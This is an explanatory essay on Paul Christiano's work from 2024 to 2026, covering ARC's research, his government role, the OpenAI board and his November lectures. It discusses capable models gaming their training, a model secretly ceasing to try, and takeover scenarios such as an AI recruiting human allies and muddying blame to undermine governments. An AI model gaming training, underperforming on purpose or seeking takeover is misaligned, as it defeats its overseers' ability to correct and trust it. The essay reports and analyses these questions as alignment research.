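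Christiano never left ARC entirely, though. He was an author of the backdoor paper, which came out after he had joined the government, and he is one of six authors of the May 2026 paper on random networks, ARC's strongest result of the period. That paper uses an algorithm he helped to introduce in 2022. He also sat on the contest's organising committee, along with two of his co-authors and two people from AIcrowd. These credits don't show how much of the work was his. ARC announced his return three months after the May 2026 paper.

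The contest brought in hundreds of people from outside ARC, and some of them, like 504aldo and Team Puffi, extended ARC's method in ways that ARC hadn't. But ARC chose the problem, supplied the starting code and offered the prizes. Work on the trained networks of AlgZoo would be clearer evidence of independent interest, because ARC set a challenge for them but announced no prize.

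## Government, return to ARC and the OpenAI board

In ARC's early years, alongside its theoretical work, Christiano started a team called ARC Evals, which tested leading AI models independently of the companies that built them. The team later became METR, a separate organisation that Beth Barnes founded and runs. Christiano advised METR and sat on its board, but METR now lists him as a former adviser with no current affiliation.

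The split left ARC with only its theoretical work. When Christiano went into government in April 2024, it was to do the other kind.

### Two years of testing models

At the US AI Safety Institute, Christiano was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) adds that he would help write guidance on such tests and on reducing the risks they uncovered. He stayed when the institute became CAISI under a new administration, and later became a senior technical adviser there.

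This work had little to do with his proposals. A test might show that a model can help someone break into a computer network, but not whether the model is trying to do what its user wants.

Christiano's name appears on three ARC papers from the period: one on backdoors, one on estimators that can't predict their own errors, and a May 2026 paper on random networks. He seems to have published no essays of his own on alignment theory between April 2024 and August 2026, after writing them steadily for a decade. Introducing his lectures in Christiano and Wiblin, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said his only frustration was how little Christiano had published in recent years.

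ARC doesn't seem to have slowed down without him. In 2025, when ARC adopted the goal of beating random sampling, one of its researchers wrote in *Competing with sampling* that progress was the fastest since 2022. The main loss from the government years was the public essays and comment threads in which Christiano used to explain why he was dropping one idea for another.

### The case for going back

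Christiano announced his return to ARC in early August 2026. He planned to spend the next six months mainly on its research, and Jacob Hilton would stay on as vice-president of research. In *Returning to ARC* he explains why he chose a long-term theoretical project when so much alignment work was urgent.

He starts from his estimate of a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He divides most current research into three kinds, and thinks the methods within each could easily fail together:

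| Kind of research | How it could break down |
|---|---|
| Adjusting training so that models behave well in new situations | Very capable models may game their training however developers set it up |
| Monitoring models, or removing their incentive to take over | People may not recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out |
| Detecting misalignment with tests or by looking inside models | Developers may find a problem that no available method can fix |

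If all three fail, the remaining option is to delay AI development while someone finds another approach. Christiano expects a delay to last months or years, and thinks even four years is less likely than not. He also expects that period to be chaotic, with people busy with immediate threats. AI systems would help, but their strategic and conceptual work might still be "slop" that looks good in the short term. He would therefore rather do some of the thinking now.

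Christiano doubts that researchers will understand the problem better once they have seen the methods fail, because he expects the failures to be larger versions of what models already do.

### Two bets

ARC's plan is to explain how a network produces its behaviour in training, use the explanation to predict what it will do elsewhere, and then train against the prediction. Christiano says this depends on two bets.

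The safer bet is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Suppose someone simulates balls bouncing around a pool table and expects them to spread out evenly, but they gather on one side. An analysis of how the balls move will eventually explain this, and its predictions will then roughly match the simulation. Christiano says that people have eventually found an explanation in essentially every such case.

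Neural networks are the exception so far. GPT-5.6 solves a high proportion of randomly generated maths problems, but nobody can predict the proportion by analysing the model instead of running it and counting the correct answers. Christiano thinks networks differ from other computations only in being far more complex, and that this bet is very likely to succeed.

The riskier bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians have found and reliably explained thousands of interesting patterns by hand. Developers now find much more complicated behaviour by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's weights, and ARC hopes that the same method can find the explanations. Christiano thinks this is less likely than not.

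The history of mathematics gives limited support to Christiano's claim. Mathematicians explained patterns that a person could notice, which are probably easier to explain than whatever a model with trillions of weights has learned from the internet. The claim is about how the difficulty grows, and there are no examples yet from anywhere near that scale.

He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do so for models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

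He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would cut the risk by a couple of percent of its size, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If success removed a 20% risk entirely, a 10% chance of success would cut the risk by two percentage points on average, five times his estimate. The difference presumably reflects the chance that success would not remove all the risk, or that someone would have succeeded without ARC's work now. He thinks very few other projects offer as much.

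He also says that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027. None of his earlier proposals included a similar timeline.

### Readers' objections

#### Whether existing methods work at all

Several readers disputed the estimate that existing methods have a 70 to 80% chance of lasting. One argued that the methods had failed before anyone tried to scale them up, since Christiano himself said current models were already misaligned. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work out of a system without it taking over. He thought existing systems wouldn't take over, and that developers could push existing methods much harder than they were doing.

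Christiano thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but that a takeover happens anyway because developers apply them badly. In that case, the best use of a researcher's time may be to apply them better. He called this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

The same reader replied that most of what companies call alignment is ordinary reinforcement learning in environments vaguely associated with good behaviour. The reader also thought that recent security incidents had occurred at similar rates in all companies' models, despite large differences in how much the companies invested in alignment. Christiano said he counted such reinforcement learning among the existing techniques and thought it more likely to help than the reader did, but he didn't address the incidents. The reader's impression of them, if right, suggests that current methods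 make less difference than Christiano's estimate assumes.

#### What an explanation would be good for

Another reader asked what ARC would learn from explaining a chess program if no human could read the explanation. Christiano said the explanation should predict how often the program beats another one from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. It would never include a statement that the program isn't trying to win. But if the program stopped trying in certain games, its estimated chance of winning those games would fall, because a full explanation has to include whatever makes trying lead to winning.

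He applied the same reasoning to takeovers. Developers would ask how likely it is that something would look "horribly wrong" if they investigated an incident, and the estimate should rise sharply when a model begins a takeover attempt. This fails if the model takes over so completely that an investigation would find nothing. Christiano acknowledged this gap, which is the same problem as the diamond and the fake screen.

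Training a model against such estimates might teach it to game the explanation instead of the test. Christiano replied that a model can always behave in training as a well-behaved model would, so a penalty based on behaviour would treat both the same. An estimate based on how the model works could predict that it will behave differently later, and developers could penalise that directly. He added that ARC would still have to check its methods against a model that was trying to get a good score.

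#### Whether alignment is in the model at all

The longest objection was that even a complete analysis of a network could not reveal whether it is aligned. The commenter argued that alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves, what they meant and what happens as a result. For example, to decide whether an employee acted as his manager intended, one has to know why she made the request, whether she was mistaken, whom the work affected and whether he could have asked her. None of that is in the employee's brain, and the commenter doubted that "what the manager wanted" could be defined in general.

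On this view, a full account of the computation doesn't show which of its features matter. Somebody has to decide what counts as manipulation or as a justified departure from instructions before formal methods can be applied. The commenter accepted that explanations could give strong assurance about narrow questions, such as whether a system had used data it shouldn't have or taken an irreversible step without asking.

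Christiano doesn't seem to have answered this directly. His reply to the next reader, who asked how ARC would preserve the intended meaning of a property, comes closest. ARC is currently working on computations, where the meaning is exact, and will then move on to things people can observe, which are still easy to define. The difficult part is pointing to something that nobody can define or observe directly, such as whether the diamond is there. He would like to describe it as whatever causes certain regularities in what people see, and called his reasons for thinking this would work "far from a complete story."

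The objection is weaker against ARC's plan than it looks, because ARC doesn't intend to determine from the weights whether a model is "aligned". People would choose the question, and the explanation would only help to estimate the answer. Christiano's definition of alignment is also less demanding than the commenter's, since an employee who tries to help but misjudges the situation still counts as aligned. But someone still has to write the question. Two months earlier, the ARC researcher Mike Winer had called the definition of good behaviour the most neglected part of the programme. He and the commenter agree on what is missing, but Winer regards it as work to be done, while the commenter doubts that formal methods can do it.

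#### Shorter exchanges

Christiano wrote in the thread that ARC couldn't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard. One reader later claimed there to have computed the accuracy of ARC's unexplained 432-parameter network exactly from its weights, using a tool that isn't public. The result matched a sampled figure to all six decimal places. Sampled figures contain random error, so the match may mean that the tool was scoring the same samples.

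Another called the plan a bet that P equals NP, the unproven and widely doubted idea that any problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Christiano replied that ARC might well fail, but that this was unrelated to whether P equals NP. Three other questions seem to have gone unanswered: whether the method extends to models that keep learning after release, whether it covers many agents interacting over long periods, and whether compact explanations of a model's abilities would help people build more powerful models.

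### A seat at OpenAI

On 9 September 2026, five weeks after his announcement, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. The committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, oversees safety practices across OpenAI, including the company.

His government role shrank as a result. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will recuse himself as a government adviser from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He can still advise CAISI, but no longer on testing models, which the institute hired him to do in 2024.

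Christiano published his reasons the same day in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly, and said his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices. He asked outsiders to judge OpenAI, like other developers, by behaviour and results they could verify.

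Christiano was mainly worried about the speed of AI progress. OpenAI had predicted that AI might do all of its research within 18 months, and his own guess ranged from several months to several years. After that, he thought, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. That would leave little time to finish a theoretical programme, which may be part of why he gives ARC only a 10% chance.

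### The November lectures

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series on AI safety, in Toronto on 9, 10 and 11 November. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) lists the subjects as alignment, control of self-improving AI, and governance. He opened by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Wiblin's introduction, Christiano was speaking only for himself, not for OpenAI or its board.

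Much of what Christiano said was about politics rather than training methods. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him on how an AI system could recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether the AI, a government or a company was to blame. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he also predicted that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to review AI. Iterated amplification was a proposal for making this reliance on AI safe.

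In an interview published on 16 November, he called for a pause. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government*, summarises the argument that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Otherwise, China might steal the system of a company that slowed down for safety.

The odds Christiano gave between August and November can look inconsistent because they concern different events:

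| Month | Event | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| August | Existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI | 20 to 30% |
| September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control within one year | 4% |
| September | The same within three years | 15% |
| November | AI takeover, if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | About 50% |
| November | AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, without a slowdown | 1 in 3 |

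The September figures allow for whatever people do in response, while the November figures assume that nobody slows down. The last row is also about what AI could do rather than what it will do. The figures are all his personal judgements. He said in the first lecture that no model or set of comparable past events could supply a number.

Patel also reports that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and that the hope is that AI systems will find the solution while they are rapidly improving. That hope fits awkwardly with the August essay, where he warned that AI systems might still do poor conceptual research at that time. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi (2026) thought Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

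In August Christiano promised to write more about why ARC might succeed. His best-known public work since then has been the board statement, the lectures and the interview, which are mostly about the risk and what governments and companies should do. ARC's prize contest continued into October, but there is no clear sign yet of a technical result since his return.
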